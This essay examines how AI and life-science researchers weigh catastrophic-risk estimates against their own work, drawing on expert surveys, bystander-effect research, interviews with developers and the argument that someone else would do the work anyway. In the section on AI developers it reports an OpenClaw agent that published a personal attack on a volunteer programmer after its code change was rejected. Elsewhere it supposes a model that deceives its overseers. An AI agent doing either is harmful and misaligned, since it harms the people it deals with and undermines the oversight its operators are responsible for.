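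Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered most of these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought little or hardly at all about the subject, the median estimate of the risk was still 5%. The assumptions Dietterich complained about do not explain the result either, because the three extinction questions did not require respondents to assume superhuman machines, and their medians were no lower.

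Grace's evidence makes it unlikely that the 5% median arose because worried researchers were more likely to respond. But it also supports Dietterich's deeper objection that few respondents had carefully analysed the risk. If people who can barely remember thinking about a question give the same median as everyone else, the figure may be what a thoughtful person writes down for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed enormously, but each had written out steps that a reader could dispute, while the survey's 5% comes with no such steps.

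There are other signs that the respondents were guessing. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. In separate research that Grace and her colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of the risk from AI that were almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers are so easily swayed. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and respondents who had thought hard about the subject gave figures that were similar to the others' or slightly higher.

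She concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, but gives two reasons for asking anyway. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. Governments also have to act on somebody's guess, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. These are good reasons to run the surveys, but they do little to justify the headlines, because the answers show that a large share of AI researchers do not dismiss the possibility of a catastrophe without measuring how likely it is.

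They also don't show how many respondents were thinking of extinction. Grace admits that much of the probability may come from outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, and some respondents mentioned such outcomes in written comments. Other writers often ignore this distinction. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean answer to the 100-year version of the question, 14.4%, as an estimate of "extinction risk".

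### Academics, industry and safety researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares the views of people in different jobs. Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements, taken from objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews, but did not ask for probabilities. The survey defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

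| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
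| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The first two percentages add up to more than 100%, so at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may have had more immediate dangers in mind, such as misuse of existing systems. They may also have agreed in principle that researchers should be concerned, without being concerned about AGI themselves.

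People in industry were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, as one would expect if they played down a danger in their own work, but the groups were tiny. The averages suggest that seven safety researchers and fourteen people in industry answered, since every average is a multiple of 1/7 for the first group and 1/14 for the second. With so few respondents, the gap between industry and academics on that statement could easily be chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too wide to dismiss as chance, but most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme, which also funded Field's work.

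Field thought that much of the scepticism came from ignorance of the arguments. About 63% of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since people who worry about AI read more about it. Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and opinions barely changed afterwards. One short text is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, the arguments should have had more effect on people new to them.

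Safety specialists also give higher probabilities of catastrophe than others do. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, and nine said 70% or more. None said less than 5%, whereas at least half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 said 5% or less.

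The organisers warned that their respondents had already decided these risks were worth devoting their careers to. The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment was the larger danger. Another would not count a future without humans as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

An audience can be just as strongly self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees at the Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. People who think the danger is great are more likely to attend a talk about it or work on preventing it. Working among others who agree may then raise their estimates further, and a survey that asks each person only once cannot separate the two effects.

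### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, puts questions to a standing panel that includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, a threshold far short of extinction. It asked for two estimates, one assuming that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one assuming that AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

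| Median expert's estimate of such a catastrophe | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert thought the danger by 2100 would be five times greater if AI advances rapidly. Two researchers could therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be but give very different overall values for p(doom) because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

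Researchers who publicly estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe seldom use the same conditions. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming that governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects all three estimates. Williams's figure might be much lower without that assumption, so Williams is not necessarily more pessimistic than Irving.

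### What a stated risk commits a person to

All of these numbers are estimates of the risk from the whole field, not from any one person's work. Many of the people AI Impacts asked may contribute almost nothing to that risk, since publishing at a leading conference does not require working on frontier systems. Someone who improves software for reading medical scans, for example, might expect an AI catastrophe without doing work that could cause one. People in industry were also less likely to respond. In a sample that AI Impacts checked, their share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents.

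In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought highly capable AI was more likely to have good long-run results than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad result. These views are consistent, but the optimists would still need an argument for accepting that risk on behalf of everyone else.

The AI Impacts survey does contain one piece of evidence about what people who see a substantial risk want done. It asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Only 35% chose slower progress, while 27% preferred the current speed and 39% something faster. On the general extinction question, 47% had put the risk at 10% or more. Different random groups may have answered the two questions, but if the groups were alike, at least 12% of the researchers both saw a risk of 10% or more and did not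 prefer a slower pace. (Using the lower figures from the question with five results, the minimum is 3%.)

Those researchers cannot have been relying on the replaceability argument. They were told in the question to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so no rival would pull ahead if progress slowed. They may have thought that the danger did not depend on speed, or that delay had its own dangers and drawbacks.

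Opinion may have shifted since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Unlike the earlier question, this one was about frontier systems and offered the option of stopping, so comparing the two results does not show whether opinion changed.

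In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also described the worry that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Yet 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. A researcher can hold all three views if they expect other people to do the work.

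### The missing link between estimates and careers

No published survey appears to have asked employees of frontier AI companies both how likely they think a catastrophe is and either what they work on or whether they plan to stay. AI Impacts compared researchers in industry and academia and found a median risk estimate of at least 5% in both groups, but its "industry" group includes many companies that don't train frontier models. Field recorded respondents' current work but didn't ask how likely they thought a catastrophe was or what they planned to do. In 2007, 15% of life scientists said that concern about misuse had changed how they worked, but there is no comparable figure for AI researchers.

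Evidence from inside the frontier companies is less systematic. In July 2026, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will speed up beyond human ability to understand or control the results. The statement gives no probabilities, and the signatures don't show what employees who didn't sign believe.

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and denied that this was marketing. According to his posts, quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), many executives and senior researchers choose words that sound sensible when they talk to the press but express fear in private. If so, their public estimates are lower than their real ones. But Coxon had just resigned over the danger, and may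 have talked mostly with colleagues who shared his fears, or remembered those conversations best.

Even a good survey of current staff would be hard to interpret. Their estimates could be lower because the most worried people have resigned, or because staff have adjusted their beliefs to suit their jobs. Telling these apart would require surveying the same people repeatedly, from before they joined until after they left.

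So far there are only individual cases to go on, and they do not suggest that researchers' estimates of the risk determine their career choices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists public estimates, including 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

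## Treating the danger as someone else's responsibility

A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more may even accept that their own work adds to the danger, but still think that controlling it is the job of colleagues, managers, safety staff or the government. Sometimes they are right, but people also tend to feel less responsible simply because others are present.

### The seizure experiment

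*Diffusion of responsibility* means that each person feels less responsible for an outcome when many people share in it. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with New York University students, described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Each student sat alone in a small room and discussed the strains of college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not know how the other listeners were responding. The experimenters timed how long each student took to come out and report the seizure.

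| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported it before the victim's voice cut out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané suggested three reasons why people might be less likely to help when others are also listening. The listeners share the duty to act, they share the blame for not acting, and each may assume that somebody else has already gone for help.

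Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still trying to decide what to do. Students in the larger groups said the other listeners had not affected their behaviour, although the results show otherwise. Scientists may be equally poor judges of why they leave a danger to other people.

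The victim needed only one helper, so they were less badly off than the percentages suggest. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of responding in time, the chance that at least one of them does is 84%, almost the same as when there is only one listener. In dangerous research, by contrast, a researcher who holds back removes only their own contribution to the danger. The students had also done nothing to cause the seizure, whereas researchers help to create the danger that they leave to others.

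### Diffusion, displacement and division of labour

Several other things resemble diffusion of responsibility. Suppose ten people at a laboratory meeting hear a plan for an experiment that might make a virus resistant to drugs.

| What happens next | Name |
|---|---|
| All ten are uneasy, and each waits for another to object | Diffusion of responsibility |
| A junior researcher has doubts but goes ahead because the head of the laboratory approved the plan | Displacement of responsibility |
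| The group sends the plan, with everything it knows about the danger, to a committee that has the expertise and power to stop it | Legitimate division of labour |
| After an accident, investigators find that ten people each made a small part of the decision, and cannot say who was responsible | The problem of many hands |

The psychologist Albert Bandura counted diffusion and displacement of responsibility as forms of moral disengagement, his term for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for harmful conduct. A legitimate division of labour need not involve self-deception, because someone is actually dealing with the danger.

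Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher writing about government officials, named the problem of many hands in 1980. It is the difficulty of assigning blame afterwards when many people contributed to an outcome, and it can arise even if everyone involved felt fully responsible. Diffusion of responsibility concerns how responsible people feel while they can still act, and it can happen even when an outsider would easily see who was at fault.

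Diffusion of responsibility also differs from the replaceability argument. Someone who makes that argument may feel entirely responsible for their work but believe that refusing to do it would change nothing.

### Interviews with senior AI and biotechnology researchers

For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), the political theorists Nathan and Hyams, of the University of Warwick, interviewed fifteen researchers, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. They asked both groups the same questions about catastrophic risks and who should control them, in interviews of 30 to 80 minutes. They started with their own and their colleagues' contacts, asked those people to suggest others, and then looked for interviewees who would fill gaps in seniority, field, location, gender and policy experience. Four-fifths of the fifteen were in the United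 States, and more than a third were at the top of their field. Nathan and Hyams wanted to learn how such people reason and did not claim that the fifteen represented their professions.

Nathan and Hyams sorted what they heard into four themes. The first was an "engineering mindset", a strong preference for finding out how things work and building them. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and wished never to have to think about it. An epidemiologist recognised that governance was important but did not really understand how it comes about or why it fails. Nathan and Hyams noticed that these researchers treated interest in governance as a matter of taste, and thought a scientist could reasonably lack it.

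The second theme was self-government. Many interviewees thought that scientists had to help regulate their own work because nobody else understood it well enough, though one AI expert compared this to putting foxes in charge of a chicken coop. A senior biologist said the difficulty was that "we can't get anyone else to govern us". This biologist had helped set up a voluntary consortium of companies that make DNA to order, which covers about 80% of orders. The biologist had met people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who then released it.

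The third theme was incentives. Interviewees explained their colleagues' behaviour mainly by money and careers. Nathan and Hyams suspected that this explanation could itself be a way of shifting responsibility to others, since it puts the cause of scientists' behaviour outside the scientific community.

Norms and persuasion, the fourth theme, played a smaller part. The biologist from the DNA consortium preferred reforms that suited everyone's interests and said, "I'm not trying to convince anybody." When asked, the biologist acknowledged having once been convinced by something. A few interviewees said effective altruism was a reason some people keep working on governance when most lose interest.

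### Concerned researchers who think their colleagues are not

Despite the engineering mindset, many interviewees had detailed opinions about policy, including how journals should handle dangerous information, how to screen DNA orders, and whether the pause on gain-of-function research had been wise. But they tended to present themselves as exceptions in a field that did not care. One computer scientist said that people working towards AGI know somebody will have to create laws and institutions to control it, but "they're just thinking that it's somebody else's job".

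That remark is one computer scientist's opinion of other people. The scientist also told the interviewer that they were happier when they could concentrate on understanding and building things, so they shared some of the attitude they criticised.

Nathan and Hyams offered two interpretations. Scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, so each wrongly believes the rest are indifferent. Or most scientists may really be indifferent, and the study may have attracted the few who are not. The second interpretation is plausible because people with something to say about catastrophic risk are more likely to agree to be interviewed about it.

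Separate evidence supports the first interpretation. Most attendees at the 2008 meeting in Budapest greatly underestimated how many American life scientists had changed their work because of concern about misuse. Scientists who underestimate their colleagues' concern that badly will probably keep quiet about their own, and their silence will then mislead others. The students in the seizure experiment were in a similar position, since none could hear how the other listeners were reacting.

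A researcher who thinks all their colleagues are indifferent cannot also assume that one of them is dealing with the danger. If they leave it to anyone, it must be people outside the field, such as lawmakers. So the attitude the computer scientist described is closer to displacement than to diffusion.

### Scrutinising the field next door

When the interviewees did discuss dangers, they often talked about those of a neighbouring field. One had watched DNA synthesis companies develop rules for screening orders and was amazed that researchers who design entirely new proteins had nothing similar. Another doubted that people developing new weapons could keep dangerous information from spreading.

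Nathan and Hyams call this pattern "Collingridge misalignment", after David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that a technology may be too entrenched to reform by the time it has developed. If he was right, people who work on a technology early have more influence over it than they realise. In these interviews, the researchers with that influence tended to disregard it, while those interested in governing the technology worked in adjacent areas and had little power over it. There were exceptions, including an artificial life researcher who worried about AI systems with the wrong goals.

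The pattern may have an innocent cause. Outsiders can notice a danger that insiders have stopped seeing, and insiders sometimes know that a danger that alarms outsiders is small, as Fouchier believed about his own laboratory. Scientists can also lose friends and grants by criticising their own field, a risk they don't face when criticising a neighbouring one. Whatever the cause, if researchers examine only neighbouring fields, the people who design a field's experiments will not be among its critics.

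### Life scientists and their safety staff

Some scientists take a narrow view of their duties. *Mismatched and misaligned* (Hey, 2024) describes interviews from 2022 with 11 laboratory researchers and 5 people who worked on biosafety or biosecurity, all in or close to American university laboratories that engineer whole genomes and organisms. In informal conversations, such as over meals at conferences, Hey heard scientists say "I just do the science" and that what others did with it was not a laboratory researcher's responsibility. They called the official programme for studying the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics (ELSI) "that ELSI stuff".

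In the interviews, the researchers felt responsible for helping to solve droughts and pandemics, keeping the United States ahead in biotechnology and saving younger colleagues from tedious work. All of these duties gave them a reason to do more research, and to do it quickly. One early-career researcher asked what had been lost by developing COVID-19 vaccines so carefully, and said that "being slow can be quite dangerous".

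The same researcher wanted better training in ethics and asked, "if I have an ethical question, who do I go to?" They thought their colleagues would have neither the time nor the background for such a conversation. Scientists can leave ethics to specialists only if they can find one. Hey chose these laboratories because they worked on whole organisms, not because their work was especially dangerous, so researchers who alter pandemic viruses might answer differently.

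Scientists can rely too heavily on their laboratories' safety specialists. Greene, Palmer and Relman, in *Motivating Proactive Biorisk Management* (2023), reviewed earlier studies of how life scientists handle risk when no rule compels them to. They warned that scientists sometimes overestimate what biosafety staff know and can do, and so leave safety to them. But the staff depend on what scientists report. In three surveys that Greene and colleagues cite, between 25% and 38% of laboratory researchers said they had been involved in an accident and had not reported it.

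The review also describes an inconsistency in life scientists' views on regulation. They strongly prefer managing dual-use risks themselves to having outsiders do it, but nearly all their usual arguments against outside regulation apply equally to self-regulation. If the risk is tiny, or if somebody will do the research anyway, then scientists have nothing to manage either. Some may favour self-regulation because they expect it not to restrict their work.

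Others may not know that anyone expects anything of them. In 2005, more than 60 national science academies endorsed a statement that scientists have an obligation to do no harm. In *Caring, the problem within*, Simon Wain-Hobson writes that most of the scientists he has discussed it with had never heard of it. He campaigns against gain-of-function research and did not say how many people he had asked, but the Swiss interviews also found that scientists had little training on misuse.

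### AI developers

Researchers have interviewed AI developers about responsibility more often than virologists. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia, a third each from universities, public bodies and companies. Their projects ranged from government chatbots to autonomous weapons. All said that ethics mattered, but they placed much of the responsibility with the law, their employers and their clients. One called their employer "a highly, highly ethical company" but could not remember what its motto stood for. Once a system was in use, the interviewees also assigned responsibility to its users and to the system itself.

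The developers did keep some responsibility, mainly for technical choices that nobody else could make. One said that someone always tells you what to do but not how to do it. Yet some also said that the clients and executives instructing them did not understand the systems they were ordering. One said that accountability never came up with clients, "because they don't understand what they don't understand". Developers who leave ethical decisions to such clients are relying on people who cannot make those decisions well.

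Most AI products contain parts that many different people have made. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, and almost always thought that dealing with it was a job for someone outside their own team. Their reasons depended on where they worked:

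- One developer of general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes machines for making pipes. A customer had used the pipes for gun barrels, and he did not see how he could have stopped that.
- An engineer who had built a translation system from existing components did not take full responsibility for the components, and expected the client who deployed the system to deal with any bias in it.
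- A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for military customers had programme managers to deal with the users, so he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

The toolmaker placed responsibility on the people who use his tools, the translation engineer on his suppliers and his client, and the technical lead on colleagues who talk to customers. Widder and Nafus blame much of this on modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. Modularity lets thousands of people work on one system without learning what it is for. The translation engineer did not seem to be making excuses, as he had apologised at the start because he thought his project was too simple to be useful to a study of ethics.

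Some engineers felt differently once they saw the consequences. One had a client who wanted software to track garment workers' movements, and she watched videos of the workers, whose shifts ran from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. Another engineer said it was hard when people outside work asked whether AI was killing people with drones, because he could not deny it.

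Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 of them technical staff and the rest specialists in law or in AI's social effects. They marked 23 passages about responsibility being diluted within an organisation, 24 about it being diluted between organisations, and 20 about people who had no contact with professional standards or did not know of them. One engineer compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined a developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component." *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another.

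Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, unless the arrangements change. Their main example is OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). An OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer after the agent's proposed change to a software project was rejected, and for more than a week nobody could find out who was running it. This made it very difficult for others to hold the operator to account. But the operator presumably knew they were running the agent, and they had a duty to supervise it whether or not anyone else could identify them.

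These studies mostly concern bias, privacy and other harms far short of extinction, and none focused on frontier AI companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, found relatively little work on even ordinary AI supply chains. An engineer at a frontier company has fewer outsiders to blame, because the company trains its own models and decides when to sell them. But the company also employs safety researchers, and colleagues who do capabilities research can easily regard the danger as the safety team's job.

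### When sharing reduces what each person owes

Involving more people does not automatically reduce each person's duty. Suppose two technicians must both confirm that a sample is harmless before it leaves a high-containment laboratory. If each signs without looking because the other is supposed to check, each has neglected their whole duty.

Adding people also doesn't necessarily reduce how much each one contributes to a risk. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 researchers share equally in a 10% risk, so each adds 0.01 percentage points. If another 1,000 join them and the total risk stays at 10%, each person's contribution falls by half. But if the newcomers do additional work that is just as dangerous and the total rises to 20%, each person still adds 0.01 points. Diffusion of responsibility could make people feel less responsible in both cases, although they contribute less only in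 the first.

Sharing responsibility can legitimately reduce how much each person has to do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that regulators allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It concerns the organisations that build and use AI systems, but the same four criteria work for individuals. An accountant at a frontier AI company has little knowledge, control or capacity to prevent harm, and contributes at most a little. A researcher who discovers during a test that a model deceives its overseers may have contributed nothing to that behaviour, but may for a time be the only person who knows about it, and so has a duty to tell someone.

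Researchers can reasonably leave a danger to someone else if that person has taken on the job and has the knowledge and power to do it. The researchers must also share what they know and not ignore signs that the person is failing. In several of the cases above, at least one of these conditions was missing. Some of the Australian developers' clients did not understand what they were buying, safety staff cannot act on accidents that nobody reports, and the interviews that Nguyen and colleagues analysed include a few passages about people with formal responsibility but no authority to intervene. According to the computer scientist's remark, somebody still had to build the institutions that would control AGI.

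Researchers who have publicly said that control is inadequate have the least excuse for assuming that others are handling the danger. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, may have other good reasons to keep working, but they cannot consistently give that as a reason.

### The reply that specialists cannot also be regulators

Scientists have a fair answer to some of this criticism. Virologists and machine-learning engineers have no training in law or public policy, and working on either takes them away from work they do well. They also have a conflict of interest. Fouchier's calculation of the risk from his own laboratory shows how far favourable assumptions can lower an estimate, which is a reason not to give scientists more power to judge themselves. *What's my role?* (2024) reports that Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands was to create additional oversight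 bodies and divide conflicting responsibilities among different organisations.

This is a good argument for independent regulators, but a scientist who makes it should want them. Most of the American life scientists surveyed in 2007 wanted the lead scientist to judge the research first, and only a minority wanted more federal oversight. On the whole, they wanted scientists to keep this responsibility, but Greene and colleagues doubt that many of them are motivated to carry it out.

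Regulators also depend on specialists for information. They usually learn of a new danger later than the people whose experiments reveal it, and if Collingridge was right, they may learn of it too late to do much. Greene and colleagues describe a hypothetical team testing an antiviral treatment that realises others could use the technique to make a pathogen more harmful. No rule requires the team to do anything, but it pauses the work and asks NIH for advice. Without having to become regulators, the scientists have told a public body about a danger it might otherwise have missed, and let people without a stake in the experiment help decide what to do.

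Researchers can reasonably leave it to a competent regulator to make and enforce the rules, but that doesn't justify adding to the danger while the rules are missing or too weak. Similarly, drivers can leave traffic law to the police and the courts, but they still have to decide how fast to drive on a road with no speed limit.

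## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

A researcher can accept that nobody else has the danger under control and that their own work adds to it, but still see no point in refusing. They may believe that if they resigned, their employer would replace them and the work would continue. Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible. In May 2023, soon after leaving Google, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have.

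Written out in full, the replaceability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If I refuse to do this work, someone else will do it.
2. If someone else will do it, my doing it makes no difference to the outcome.
3. It is not wrong to do something that makes no difference to the outcome.
4. Therefore, it is not wrong for me to do this work.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. One reason to doubt the argument is that it would excuse too much, an objection the philosopher Jonathan Glover raised in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example was a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He pointed out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer, or to run a gas chamber, and that few of us would accept the argument from any of them. Yet he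 thought the argument very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences.

### Whether someone else would really do it

Life scientists were using the argument long before the current dispute about AI. From 2004, the sociologist Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, a specialist in biological arms control, ran seminars on dual-use research for life scientists, first in Britain and later in other countries. They asked participants about experiments such as one in Australia that had unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus able to kill vaccinated mice. When discussion turned to restricting such work or its publication, participants often replied that someone else would do it or publish it anyway. This suggests that scientists readily use the argument, but not that it is their reason for continuing the work.

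Defenders of gain-of-function research often argue that foreign laboratories will make the same viruses if one country's virologists stop, or that H5N1 could acquire the same mutations naturally in birds.

The argument that someone else will do it anyway fails when the "someone else" is nature. Viruses mutate in birds at the same rate whether or not a laboratory closes, so the laboratory adds to the natural risk. Suppose that natural evolution has a 10% chance of starting a pandemic in a given decade, and that a laboratory has an independent 0.1% chance. The chance of at least one pandemic is then 10.09%, and closing the laboratory would lower it to 10%. The experiments might still help people prepare for a natural pandemic, but that is a separate argument for doing them.

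A foreign laboratory replaces the first one only if it does more of the work because the first one stopped. If it would run the same experiments anyway, the first laboratory's decision to continue means that two laboratories could have an accident instead of one. The argument that someone else will do the work anyway is stronger when the danger comes from published information. Once one team has published a method for making a virus spread through the air, a second team that publishes the same method adds little to the danger of misuse. A virologist who expects a rival to publish next month can fairly say that holding back would delay the method's release by only a month.

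Frontier AI companies employ many people with overlapping skills, so it is easier to believe that any one of them is replaceable. But if a company hires a replacement from a rival, the rival has a vacancy, which it may fill from a third company. The field makes up for the departure only when someone joins from outside. If nearly everyone with the necessary skill already works in the field, each company may fill its vacancies quickly while the field still has one researcher fewer. A company that pays far above the usual rate to keep a particular person presumably doubts that it could find someone as good.

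The excuse that someone else would have done the work is weaker for Hinton than for most of the people who use it now. For much of his career, few researchers believed in neural networks, and those who did were hard to replace. But several groups independently developed backpropagation, the training method he helped to popularise, so others would probably have developed it without him, though perhaps years later.

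### A small difference and no difference

Refusing can make a difference even if a replacement is certain, since the new person may be slower, less able or less willing to do the most dangerous parts. Glover thought people often confuse making a small difference with making none. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of his essay for an ethics course, illustrates the mistake with famine relief. One donation won't end a famine, but it may save somebody's life, and the size of the famine doesn't make that life less important.

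A harm can also seem to disappear when many people each do a little of it. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. They come back a week later with moral doubts. Every bowl holds a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from each bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, although none of them would notice the loss of the single bean that any one bandit took.

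Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, and he called this the principle of divisibility. It applies only where harm is a matter of degree, which excludes elections, because one more vote does nothing for a candidate who has already won by a thousand.

Each researcher who does dangerous work changes the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody knows in advance which piece of work will cause one. This is true even though a catastrophe, like the election result, either happens or doesn't. Parfit (1984) explained in *Reasons and Persons* why even a tiny probability can matter. It may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore the same chance of killing a million people. Engineers would also be wrong to ignore such a chance if it applied to every component of every reactor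 on every day, because there would soon be a disaster.

### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher contributes 0.01 percentage points to the risk of human extinction, as in the earlier example of a field with 1,000 people. Suppose also that if the researcher resigns, the company has a 90% chance of finding a replacement, who would be 90% as productive. On average, a successor would do 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the dangerous work, so resigning would remove the other 19% and lower the risk by 0.0019 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the researcher's whole contribution amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and resigning would prevent 152,000 of them.

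This researcher can truthfully say that most of their contribution would happen without them, but not that their work makes no difference. Someone who wanted to stay could assume a 99% chance of a replacement who is 99% as productive. The difference would then shrink to about 2% of the contribution, but that is still nearly 16,000 expected deaths. It reaches zero only if the replacement is certain to arrive and does exactly as much harm, or if a replacement who might not arrive would do enough extra harm to offset that chance.

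Other assumptions change the answer a great deal:

| What happens if the researcher resigns | Share of the contribution removed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of a replacement who does 90% as much | 19% | 152,000 fewer |
| The same, but the job also stands empty for a tenth of the time the researcher would have stayed | 27% | 217,000 fewer |
| Talent is scarce, with a 50% chance of a replacement who does 70% as much | 65% | 520,000 fewer |
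| As in the first row, but each departure leads on average to half of another | 38% | 304,000 fewer |
| 90% chance of a replacement who does 20% more harm | −8% | 64,000 more |

The row about the empty job applies only if nobody ever does the missing work. If the successor does it later, the danger may only be delayed. Delay reduces the risk if people use the time well, for instance by finding better ways to control AI systems or by passing a law. It could leave the risk unchanged or increase it if a less careful competitor used the time to catch up.

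In the last row, resigning increases the risk. With a 90% chance of replacement, resigning has this effect if the successor would do at least about 11% more harm than the researcher. A researcher who stays because of this possibility is making the insider argument and needs evidence about who the successor would be.

### How refusing affects other people

Glover thought the most promising reply to the chemical-weapons scientist was to count all the consequences of refusing the job. The scientist could look for more useful research, while the rival who took the job might not have cared whether their work was useful. Refusing on principle might also make weapons research slightly less respectable among the scientist's colleagues, whereas a rival who lost the job to the scientist would probably only complain about the shortage of jobs.

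Scientists who refuse to do the research can campaign against it without looking like hypocrites. Taking the job with a plan to work as slowly as possible means constantly deceiving an employer, and Glover doubted that most people could confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives.

These effects are sometimes tiny. Glover admitted that an obscure scientist with a large family, little money and no other prospects might have no good reason of this kind to refuse. A senior researcher at a frontier AI company has more influence. For instance, Jacob Coxon's resignation led Evan Hubinger to speak out in support.

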